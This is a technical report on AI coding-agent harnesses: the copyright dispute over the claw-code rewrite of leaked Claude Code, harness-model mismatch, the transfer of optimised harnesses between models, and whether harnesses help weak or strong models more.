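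Supporters call claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite. In a clean room, the people who write the new program never see the original source and work only from a description of what it does, so they can show that any similarity comes from the program's function rather than from copying. But Dykema says the developer used AI to translate the entire codebase, and Kilo gives much the same account. If they are right, the AI worked directly from Anthropic's source. Jenkins notes that the test for an independent work has not yet been applied to a rewrite done by AI.

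Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, said on X that the rewrite broke no copyright and that nobody could take it down. On LinkedIn, he wrote more cautiously that rewriting the code in Python "probably" meant that copyright did not apply. Dykema explains that a translation into another programming language can be a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise, if it keeps protected expression from the original. Protected expression can include a program's exact wording and, in limited circumstances, its structure. But if claw-code took only ideas and functions, it may not infringe.

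The claw-code project says independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. That is useful evidence against literal copying, but it may not rule out copying of the code's structure. Jenkins says the claim remains legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs. A Wall Street Journal passage reproduced on Slashdot reports that the programmer wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown, which suggests that the leaked code was the starting point.

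Even if claw-code did copy protected expression, its developers could argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. Dykema thinks these factors tend to favour Anthropic, because the code was unpublished and the rewrite competes with the original. Jenkins considers precedents on the other side. In cases involving Sega and Sony, courts allowed companies to copy code when making compatible products required it, and *Google v. Oracle* allowed Google to reimplement a programming interface. It is uncertain whether claw-code is different enough from Claude Code to benefit from these decisions.

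The effect on Anthropic's sales is also unclear. A later version of *Claw Code* does not accept Claude subscription logins, but it does accept keys for Anthropic's paid API. Some users may therefore still pay Anthropic for the model, while others can switch to another provider.

Trade-secret law probably offers Anthropic less help than copyright. A company must take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, and The Innovation Attorney argues that publishing the code in a public registry, for the second time, badly weakens any trade-secret claim. People who downloaded the package in the normal way also did not obtain it improperly.

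Claw-code was still online on 30 April 2026, when Jenkins described the dispute as untested. Jin had also thanked xAI, an Anthropic competitor, for a gift of Grok credit that "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

### Did open harnesses get better?

To measure the leak's effect, researchers would need to take an open harness from before 31 March, add ideas from the leaked code, and run both versions with the same model on the same tasks. None of these accounts of the leak reports doing this. The comparison by Barbaste and colleagues can't replace such a test, because their first snapshots date from April, after the leak, and they ran no benchmarks.

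Other harnesses copied features from Claude Code, but most of that copying did not require the leak. Users can see the names of hooks, the skills folder and the format of plugins on their own computers. OpenHands' division of its prompt into fixed and changing parts is harder to explain from ordinary use of Claude Code. Its developers might have learned it from the leaked source or from a collected prompt.

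Developers could already learn how to build a loop, a permission system or a memory from the published code of other harnesses. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Claude Code was the only one whose makers had not published the source.

The leaked code was still potentially more useful than a collection of prompts. Barbaste and colleagues cite experiments with automatically evolved harnesses in which tools, memory and the software between the model and its tools accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. The Claude Code leak included all of these parts. Developers could see how Anthropic had combined them in a product that many people used every day, and so avoid some trial and error. Axios called the leak "a free engineering education" for competitors. The unreleased features in the code were more distinctive, because they showed what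 Anthropic planned to build next.

People who run open-weight models were particularly interested in the leak. Kilo reports that the largest Reddit discussion was in a forum for local models, where users considered what the architecture could teach them about building similar systems. But the most concrete improvement Kilo describes was to Claude Code itself. A user claimed to have found the cause of Claude Code's excessive token use in the leaked source, with help from Codex, and to have fixed it.

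## Does a harness built for one model work with another?

People who copy a harness usually want to run a different model in it. With most combinations, the loop runs and the agent finishes some of its tasks. How many it finishes depends partly on whether the harness's tools and message format resemble those the model learned in training. If they don't, performance can fall by tens of percentage points. This loss is called harness mismatch. Users who see only the low score may conclude that the model is weak.

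### Tools and formats that a model learns in training

Developers train models for agent work by having them use particular tools. Each tool has a name and takes its inputs in a fixed form. One file editor might take a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, while another takes a piece of existing text and its replacement. Both can make the same change, but a model trained extensively with the first may make mistakes with the second, or try to call the first even when the harness doesn't have it.

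The message format can also cause problems. Many harnesses send messages in OpenAI's Chat Completions format. The server then converts them into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each message starts and whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. Different model families use different markers. The vendor of a closed model handles this conversion, but people who run an open-weight model rely on their server software to do it, and a poor conversion can make the model perform worse without causing a visible error.

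### Rebuilding the harness for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and reported that it solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not publish the harness behind that score and disclosed little about the tools. Mavrin (2026) tried to reconstruct both in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, and knew of no earlier independent reproduction of OpenAI's scores with tools.

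The first clue came from the larger gpt-oss-120b, which scored 62.4% in OpenAI's published results but only 26% in the official SWE-bench ranking. According to the logs, the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness did not define one. `apply_patch` is the file-editing tool in OpenAI's Codex, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use it in training. The failed calls stopped once Mavrin added the Codex version of the tool to the harness.

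Mavrin then looked for other tools the model might try to use. In one test, Mavrin gave the model 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs, without defining any tools, and recorded its tool calls. The most frequent call was to `container.exec`, which runs shell commands, though it appeared in only 4.8% of the samples. The model also called several tools with names beginning with `repo_browser`, which are for looking through a project's files.

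Asking the model to list its tools was less reliable. It named more than 170 `repo_browser` tools, most of them invented. It mentioned `delete_file` in 8.8% of its answers but never called it in 1,201 samples. It mentioned `apply_patch` in 2.5% of its answers but called it eight times. Mavrin therefore kept the tools that the model both described and called. These let it list a directory, search the files, open a file and apply a patch.

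The position of the tool definitions mattered as well. OpenAI's documentation puts them in the developer message, but the model did not call the tools reliably until Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message. With the directory tool defined there, the model called it in 98.6% of the prompts that asked it to explore a project, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined.

Mavrin also changed the harness's message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which puts the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate channels. As far as Mavrin knew, every available server converted Harmony into one of OpenAI's standard formats, and none could define tools in Harmony itself. Mavrin extended mini-SWE-agent to read and write Harmony's tokens directly, and to retry a malformed tool call up to ten times.

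In the new harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning and 53.3% at medium, close to the 60.7% and 53.2% that OpenAI had reported. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 91.7% with tools, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%. All three of OpenAI's scores were within Mavrin's 95% confidence intervals, which for SWE-bench Verified extended about four points either side.

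On SWE-bench Verified, the medium-reasoning result is cleaner than the high-reasoning one. At high reasoning, the model often wrote so much that it overflowed its context window of about 128,000 tokens. Mavrin reran those tasks until the agent reached a final answer, whether or not that answer passed the hidden tests. Running each task only once would give a lower score, because every overflow would count as a failure.

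The paper doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement came from fixing the mismatch. Mavrin, its only author, changed the tools, the format and the error handling without measuring their separate effects. The paper also has no score for gpt-oss-20b in the unmodified mini-SWE-agent. The 26% score is for gpt-oss-120b, and Mavrin assumes that the smaller model would do no better. If that is right, the new harness added at least 34 points to the smaller model's score. Mavrin also attributes the whole 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b to harness mismatch, but did not run that model in the new harness to check. The mismatch probably had a large effect, given the 860 failed calls.

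### One missing editing tool

*How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a simpler case from the issue tracker for Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer tried to reproduce a published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro but got about 28% with an agent whose only tool was bash. Adding `str_replace`, a tool that swaps one exact piece of text in a file for another, raised the score to 50.7%, and the confidence interval around that result included the published figure.

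This is a second-hand account of one developer's runs, so it is weaker evidence than a documented experiment. It is still informative because the reported change was so small. An agent can already edit files with bash, so the new tool didn't let the model do anything it couldn't do before. The tool may have helped because it matched one the model had used in training. Or it may have been easier to use, since editing a file through shell commands requires getting quotation marks and special characters exactly right. If the tool helped because it was easier to use, it would probably help many other models too.

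Devstral Small 2, an open-weight coding model from Mistral, also has two very different scores on SWE-bench Verified. Mavrin reports 68.0% in Mistral's own harness and 56.4% in mini-SWE-agent on the official ranking. Part of this nearly 12-point gap may come from a mismatch between the model and mini-SWE-agent. But Mistral also had good reason to choose settings that suited its model, and careful tuning can raise a score even when the ordinary harness is compatible with the model.

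A harness with few tools doesn't limit every model's performance, as mini-SWE-agent's best results on the same benchmark show. The same minimal harness may therefore work well with one model but make another perform much worse.

### Established harnesses compared

The differences can be much smaller between established harnesses that a model can already use. Sukhareva compares results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where two models scored slightly higher in their own companies' harnesses than in Terminus 2, which is designed for any model. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% in Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2. Each pair of results used the same reasoning effort.

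Kimi K3 shows a similar difference. Moonshot AI reported 88.3% in its own harness, Kimi Code, while the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 85.0% in a harness of its own. An open-weight model can also do well in a competitor's harness. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Claude Code for the official SWE-bench Verified evaluation of its M3 model and reported 80.5%. Other models might not do as well in Claude Code, because developers can train a model to work in an existing harness.

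Other comparisons show much larger gaps, even between widely used harnesses. For the main comparison in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different harnesses. The model scored 71.9% with Codex, 62.9% with Terminus 2 and 47.2% with OpenCode. It scored 69.7% with a bare harness that had only a shell tool, so OpenCode's extra features evidently didn't help here.

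Some of these gaps may reflect time limits rather than incompatible tools, as the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 did in *Benchmarks as Software*. Lin and colleagues counted any run longer than an hour as a failure.

### Moving an optimised harness to other models

Four research teams have tested transfer more directly. Each built a system that automatically improves a harness while the model stays fixed. The system runs an agent on a set of tasks, uses a language model to analyse the failures and rewrite parts of the harness, and then repeats the cycle. The teams then replaced the agent's model with another one without optimising the harness again.

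Lin and colleagues started from the single-shell harness and revised it over ten rounds with GPT-5.4, raising the harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Each change came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix, and the system could undo changes that didn't work.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, optimised a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and raised its Terminal-Bench score from 72.2% to 80.6%. The harness also keeps a record of earlier successes and failures, and uses similar cases from it to adjust to each new task.

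The optimised harness in *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks on a simulated smartphone.

In *HarnessNet*, Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models. Four copies of Qwen3.5-9B, each with its own harness, cooperated on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the harnesses, and the share of tasks solved rose from 16.5% to 69.7%.

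The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the model.

| Study and test set | Source model | Target model | Baseline | With the moved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| | | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
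| Huang and colleagues: Terminal-Bench, 18 tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| | | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |
| Park and colleagues: GAIA2, 300 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% | 5.6 |
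| Qiu and colleagues: ALFWorld, 109 tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 8B | 9.2% | 68.8% | 59.6 |
| | | Ornith 1.5 9B | 11.9% | 49.5% | 37.6 |

The studies measure improvement against different baselines. Lin and colleagues compared the result with their single-shell harness, Huang and colleagues with each model's base setting, and Park and colleagues with the benchmark's default agent. Qiu and colleagues used the first, unoptimised version of their own harness. Ornith did worse with that version than with no harness, when it solved 19.3% of the tasks, so the optimised harness improved on the model alone by about 30 percentage points rather than 38.

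Every target model improved, including models from different companies, which is good evidence that an optimised harness can remain useful after a change of model. The sizes of the gains are much less certain, particularly those reported by Huang and colleagues. Their test set had only 18 tasks, so each task accounts for 5.6 points. GLM-5's gain of 23.3 points amounts to about four more tasks, and GPT-4.1's gain to less than one task. They averaged repeated runs, which reduces the effect of luck within a task, but 18 tasks are too few to represent the whole benchmark well, and they give no confidence intervals.

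Lin and colleagues used more tasks, but they tested the harness with other models on the same 89 tasks they had used to optimise it. Some of those models' gains may therefore come from fitting the harness to those tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved the harness to SWE-bench Verified and kept GPT-5.4, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, though token use fell by 12%.

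Park and colleagues ran the strongest test of a harness with a new model on new tasks. They used simulated users whose tasks the optimisation had not included, and repeated the test three times. But they moved the harness only once, from Opus to Haiku, which are made by the same company. Haiku gained 5.6 points, while Opus had gained nine.

The gains on ALFWorld are too large to be chance, but they come from more than one version of the harness. Qiu and colleagues saved a version after each round of changes, then chose one for each target model based on that model's results on 42 validation tasks. They used the sixth version for Qwen and Ornith and the seventh for Gemma. Closely related models also don't necessarily benefit equally. Ornith, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, gained less than Gemma, which comes from a different family.

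None of the four teams compared the harness they had moved to a new model with one optimised for that model. Their results show that a moved harness can beat a basic one, but not whether it is as good as one made for the new model. Lin and colleagues say that the best harness depends on the model.

These experiments also don't contradict the gpt-oss case. The target models could already complete some tasks with the baseline harnesses, and optimisation improved their results. If the shell tool or the message format had badly confused a model, its baseline score would also have been low, and the comparison would have measured only the improvement from there. A harness can therefore improve a model's results in this kind of transfer test and still leave them far below what the model could achieve with familiar tools.

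### Which parts transfer

Code that runs independently of the model's wording is probably the easiest part to reuse. Lin and colleagues added each part of their optimised harness separately to the original one. Long-term memory raised the score from 69.7% to 75.3%, new tools to 73.0%, and middleware, the code that runs between the model and its tools, to 71.9%. The new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%, but that drop is only about two tasks, so the prompt may not have done real harm.

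The new tool was an improved shell that finds requirements in files near the ones the agent is using and shows them to the model. The middleware makes the agent check its work once more before it can finish. Both could help another model in the same way. The harness can also catch a malformed tool call from any model and request a new one, although the check must be written for the format that model uses.

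Lin and colleagues conclude that the structure of a harness transfers while written strategy does not. Their test of the separate parts doesn't fully support this, because they ran it only with GPT-5.4 and only on the tasks they had used for optimisation. The largest improvement also came from memory, which consisted of 12 written lessons. One of these, to leave a margin when a task sets a performance target, is useful only for some tasks.

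Park and colleagues provide some evidence on whether an optimized prompt still helps after a change of model. GEPA, an existing method that rewrites only the system prompt, raised Opus's score on GAIA2 by 1.6 points and Haiku's by 1.4. The full harness from AutoSaddler raised them by 9.0 and 5.6 points. The GEPA prompt helped both models about equally, so its small effect wasn't due to wording that suited only one of them.

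Changes to text also carried more risk than changes to code in their experiment. Both fixed a similar share of failed tasks (58% for text and 55% for code), but changes to text broke 17% of the tasks that the agent had previously completed, compared with 8% for code. Park and colleagues measured these rates during optimisation with the source model. The results suggest that a rule in a prompt can easily affect situations its author didn't consider, and moving to another model creates more of those situations.

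Advice too specific to the original tasks can make the new agent worse. When Park and colleagues removed the steps in their method that check whether a change also helps on other tasks, the resulting harness lowered Opus's score from 53.0% to 50.6% and Haiku's from 30.0% to 26.9%. Another version, which examined each failure only briefly before proposing a fix, improved the source model but not the target. Opus gained almost five points, while Haiku scored 29.2%, slightly below the default agent.

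Qiu and colleagues saw something similar while optimising their harness. With the second revised version, Qwen solved 28.6% of the validation tasks, up from 19.0% at the start, while Gemma solved 7.1%, down from 16.7%. Later versions worked well with both models. The figures are noisy because there were only 42 tasks, but someone who tried just the second version with Gemma might reasonably have given up on using them together.

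Time and step limits may need adjusting too. Lin and colleagues fitted theirs to GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, where the harness gained 7.3 points. It gained only 2.3 points at either medium or extra-high effort, and more runs exceeded the time limit at extra-high effort. An open-weight model on slow hardware could also exceed the limit, even if its answers were just as good.

Message formats and tool definitions don't transfer reliably, but errors in them are often the easiest to find. Repeated calls to a tool that doesn't exist appear in the logs, as they did for gpt-oss-120b. If the model's developer has published a benchmark score, a much lower result on the same tasks is another warning. Mavrin needed only agent logs and a few thousand sampled responses to identify the missing tools. OpenAI had already published a software library for Harmony. If it had also published its tools and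 harness, users could have started with a compatible set-up instead of reconstructing one.

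## Does a harness help weak models less than strong ones?

People who copy a commercial harness often attach it to a weaker model than the one its makers use. How much they gain may depend on the model's strength. One hypothesis is that weak models gain more, because they lose track of their plans, make malformed edits and submit work without testing it, and software can prevent some of these mistakes. Strong models make fewer of them. The opposing hypothesis is that strong models gain more, because extra tools, plans and helper agents give a model more decisions to make, and only a strong model makes them well.

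Giving the same harness to an open-weight model and a stronger closed one narrows the gap between them if harnesses compensate for a model's weaknesses, but widens it if they amplify a model's strengths, even though both models may improve.

### Measuring the gain

The gain from a harness is the model's score with that harness minus its score with a minimal one, such as mini-SWE-agent. If the model solves a share *p* of the tasks with the minimal harness, the gain can't exceed 1 − *p*. A model that solves 30% of the tasks could gain up to 70 points, while one that solves 80% could gain at most 20. Gains therefore tend to shrink as models improve, even if the harness fixes the same share of each model's failures. Dividing the gain by 1 − *p* corrects for this ceiling and gives the net share of failures that the harness removes.

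*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects results from the public SWE-bench Verified ranking in which the same Claude model ran in both mini-SWE-agent and a larger harness. The last column of the table shows these figures after the correction. "Tools" is the name of an entry in the ranking.

| Larger harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
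|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 13.60 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 5.47 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 4.07 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 10.40 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 7.47 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.60% | 5.60 | 17% |

With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.20% of the tasks, and switching to OpenHands cut that by 13.60 points, or 29%. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 35.07% with mini-SWE-agent, and switching to OpenHands cut its failures by only 16%. If Claude 4 Sonnet gained less only because it had fewer failures left to fix, the two percentage reductions would be equal. The corresponding reductions for Tools are nearly equal, so this ceiling effect explains almost all of Claude 4 Sonnet's smaller gain there.

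The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. Accounting for this doesn't make the simple explanation fit the OpenHands results. If 16% of the tasks were impossible, OpenHands would have removed 44% of the weaker model's avoidable failures and 29% of the stronger model's.

The decline seems to continue with later models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, so the larger harness removed about 3% of the failures. However, all of these figures come from leaderboard submissions, not a controlled experiment. Teams ran the agents at different times and settings, and newer models may have had more training on such tasks.

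Low scores can distort the comparison too. Wang and Huang (*Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, 2026) ran five harnesses, including their own, on 18 tasks with four open-weight models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. One harness required a reply format that none of these models could produce reliably. Its score stayed low while the others improved, so the benefit of choosing a different harness appeared to grow with model size. Two harnesses both earned full marks on eight of the tasks, which made the benefit appear to shrink. The benefit also appeared to peak at 3.7 billion parameters, but that model came from a different family. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their four models whether the benefit rises or falls with size.

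### Ten open-weight models in two harnesses

Hu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the two hypotheses. They chose five Qwen and five DeepSeek models and ranked each family by an independent index of coding ability. They then ran every model in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, ProgramBench and GitTaskBench. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks in which an agent must use an existing software project to achieve a practical goal.

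On SWE-bench Pro, the Qwen results fit the compensation hypothesis. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max, the weakest model, to 2.67 points for Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the advantage was largest for the middle models. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent.

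DeepSeek-V4-Pro still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so a ceiling effect can't explain that last result. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can solve many tasks without the extra machinery, which may be true but doesn't explain why OpenCode fixed so few of the remaining failures. Some of those failures may come from broken tasks, which OpenAI estimated make up about 30% of the benchmark. Others may come from tasks that require an understanding of the code that no harness can supply.

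The other two benchmarks fit the amplification hypothesis better. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, models benefited starting with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other, while weaker models couldn't make good use of the larger harness. When Hu and colleagues ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 51.68 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.14 to 52.48. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gained less than one point from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro.

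Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the tasks. Fixing a reported bug follows a fairly standard routine and usually changes a few functions in a few files. Rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines of code and many decisions about what to investigate next. Developers may also have trained their models heavily on fixing bugs, which would leave less room for a harness to improve the results.

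Judging by the agents' logs, stronger models seem to make more use of a harness. In OpenCode, all five Qwen models took about 37 steps per task on SWE-bench Pro, but the average number of tool calls rose from 40 for the weakest model to 72 for the strongest, because the stronger models more often made several calls in one step. DeepSeek-R1 made only eight tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it was barely using the larger harness.

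These results are less certain than they look because the samples are small. To save money, Hu and colleagues used a random sample of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 70 from ProgramBench. On the 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the weakest Qwen model gained about 18 solved tasks and the strongest gained eight, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained two. GitTaskBench has so few tasks that each one changes a model's score by almost two points.

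Hu and colleagues also ran the models in non-thinking mode, without the long reasoning that many users would turn on. Reasoning might reduce OpenCode's advantage by replacing some of the planning it provides, or increase it by helping the weaker models choose among its tools. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception because it was built around long reasoning, and it wrote about 31,000 tokens per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with fewer than 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The low end of the DeepSeek curve therefore depends on a model that differs from the others in how much it reasons as well as in strength.

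### Harnesses that rely on the model's judgement

Before running the experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness. According to Wang and Huang's summary of the results, changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points. At the harder level of GAIA, the most capable model gained the most. This is further evidence against a general rule that harnesses help weak models more, and it carries extra weight because Starace had predicted the opposite.

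*AgentSynth* (2025) found mixed results for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A harness with explicit planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest tasks, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 still scored highest with it. Doubling a low score may add fewer points than a modest improvement in a stronger model, so this result is not necessarily strong evidence that a harness compensates for a weak model. Success fell as the tasks became harder, with or without the harness.

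Some harnesses depend much more directly on the model's judgement. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model does the task while another reviews each step and can replace it. The stronger the model was, the better this arrangement did compared with a harness made of ordinary code. A model that often makes bad decisions is also likely to make bad corrections. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four models tested, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it examined and did more harm than good.

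DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the next model up, scored 33.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 58.0% in the optimised code harness. With an unguided reviewer it scored 32.3%, and giving the reviewer guidance learned from earlier tasks raised that to 57.0%. The knowledge stored in the harness evidently helped this model, while an extra round of judgement by the same model added little.

### Moving the work into code

A harness can help a weak model most by taking decisions away from it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker closed model. The tests measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A question might be where someone will look for an object that was moved after they left the room.

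The strong model, called the builder, received 195 questions with answers. It wrote a harness, tried it on these questions, studied the errors and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 accuracy with a plain prompt and 0.76 across 57 runs with different harnesses. Every harness improved on the plain prompt. The best, which GPT-5.5 wrote inside Codex, reached 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the larger GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt.

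Much of the improvement came from answering questions with code and fixed rules instead of the model. These answered 86% of the questions in the best run. In a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.88, they answered essentially all of them, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to the score. Across the runs for which Qian and colleagues had the relevant records, the share of questions answered by code correlated strongly with accuracy (0.72), while the length of the code correlated much more weakly (0.22).

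This is an extreme case of a harness compensating for a weak model. A strong model works out the procedure once and writes it as a program, which can then run cheaply with a weak model or no model at all. A small group could therefore pay for a strong closed model only while building the harness. A weaker model can also be the builder. GPT-5.4-mini improved its own accuracy by 0.17 to 0.22 in that role.

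The method works because the tests repeat a limited number of question types with fixed answer choices, so one correct rule can answer hundreds of questions. Code answered an average of 94% of the questions on BigToM, the most regular of the four tests, but 36% on MuMA-ToM, which includes free-form dialogue. Even with the best harnesses, accuracy fell on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, to 70% at the deepest level.

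Software repair and research are much less repetitive. A harness can make sure an agent runs the tests, but nobody can write the fix for an unknown fault into it. Qian and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work. Their baseline was also a single plain prompt, so the gain of 0.42 isn't comparable with OpenCode's gains over mini-SWE-agent, which already has a working loop.

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. Their harnesses raised its accuracy by 0.11 on average, from 0.76, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 0.26. Most of this difference was a ceiling effect, because Gemini had fewer errors to remove. The harnesses removed 46% of Gemini's errors and 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's.

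Qian and colleagues report a "headroom law", a correlation of 0.75 between the gain and the room left for improvement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the baseline score. They would tend to rise together even if the final scores were unrelated to the baseline.

The harnesses hurt the stronger model, Gemini, more. They lowered its score in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and test, and never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. Most of Gemini's losses were on tests where it already did well.

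### When does a harness do more good than harm?

A new harness can make an agent fail tasks that it used to solve. Suppose the agent solves a share *p* of the tasks with its old harness. With the new one, it solves a share *r* of the tasks it used to fail (the recovery rate) and fails a share *g* of the tasks it used to solve (the regression rate). Its new score is *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. Subtracting *p* gives the gain:

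gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pg*

A harness raises an agent's score only when *g*/*r* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of tasks the agent solves without the harness, *g* is the share of those successes the harness breaks, and *r* is the share of failures it repairs. For a weaker agent with *p* = 0.3, the limit is 2.33, so the harness can break successes at more than twice the rate at which it repairs failures and still help. For a stronger agent with *p* = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so the repair rate must be more than four times the breakage rate. A harness that repairs 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes would raise the weaker agent's score by 18 points and lower the stronger agent's by two.

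If the two rates are the same for weak and strong models, a harness therefore helps weak models more. It helps strong models more only if the recovery rate rises with model strength, or the regression rate falls, by enough to outweigh this effect.

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) derives the same condition and uses it to improve agents that are already strong. The method compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, has a model identify the decision that made the difference, and turns it into short guidance with a trigger that determines when it appears. For example, when a test that the agent wrote passes, the harness may remind the agent to check whether the tests cover every requirement. The method discards guidance that would appear in almost every run, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

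Xia and colleagues developed the guidance on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from other software projects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.2% of the DeepSWE tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so the limit on *g*/*r* was 0.37. They report recoveries and regressions as shares of all runs. The table converts these shares into the rates used above and includes three other methods that started from the same model, harness and source runs.

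| Method | Recovery rate *r* | Regression rate *g* | *g*/*r* | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 47% | 23% | 0.48 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 50% | 18% | 0.36 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 43% | 15% | 0.36 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 49% | 13% | 0.27 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness and TransHarness fixed almost the same share of failures, but Meta-Harness lowered the score while TransHarness raised it, because Meta-Harness caused the agent to fail far more of the tasks it had been solving.

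Timing accounted for part of the difference. When Xia and colleagues delivered the same guidance at the first opportunity instead of waiting for its trigger, the agent recovered almost as many failures but lost more successes, and its score fell to 72.6%. Wording mattered more, since the score fell to 65.5% when they replaced the request to check the evidence with a specific correction. A strong agent is often right, so telling it to change course carries a high risk of turning a success into a failure.

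An agent's results vary between runs, so some recoveries and regressions would occur even if it ran twice in the same harness. The nearly equal recoveries and regressions for Self-Harness and RRSI may be mostly due to this variation. TransHarness's gain of 3.2 points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8. But TransHarness raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that Xia and colleagues tried, which covered three models and five harnesses, so the improvement is less likely to be pure chance.

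### A threshold that depends on the task

Hu and colleagues interpret the DeepSeek results as a threshold effect, and a version of that idea fits most of the evidence. In this version, models of intermediate ability gain the most from a harness. Below some level of ability, a model can't operate the harness or make progress on the task, so it recovers few failures. Above that level, recoveries rise quickly. As the model improves further, it solves more tasks without help, its remaining failures become harder to repair, and the harness has more successes to disrupt.

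The threshold depends on the task and on how much the harness demands of the model. Most of the ten models could do some fault repair, so SWE-bench Pro mainly shows the declining part of the curve. ProgramBench is harder, and only the newest models had reached the rising part. A harness that answers questions in code demands very little of the model, which would explain why GPT-5.4-mini could gain so much from one.

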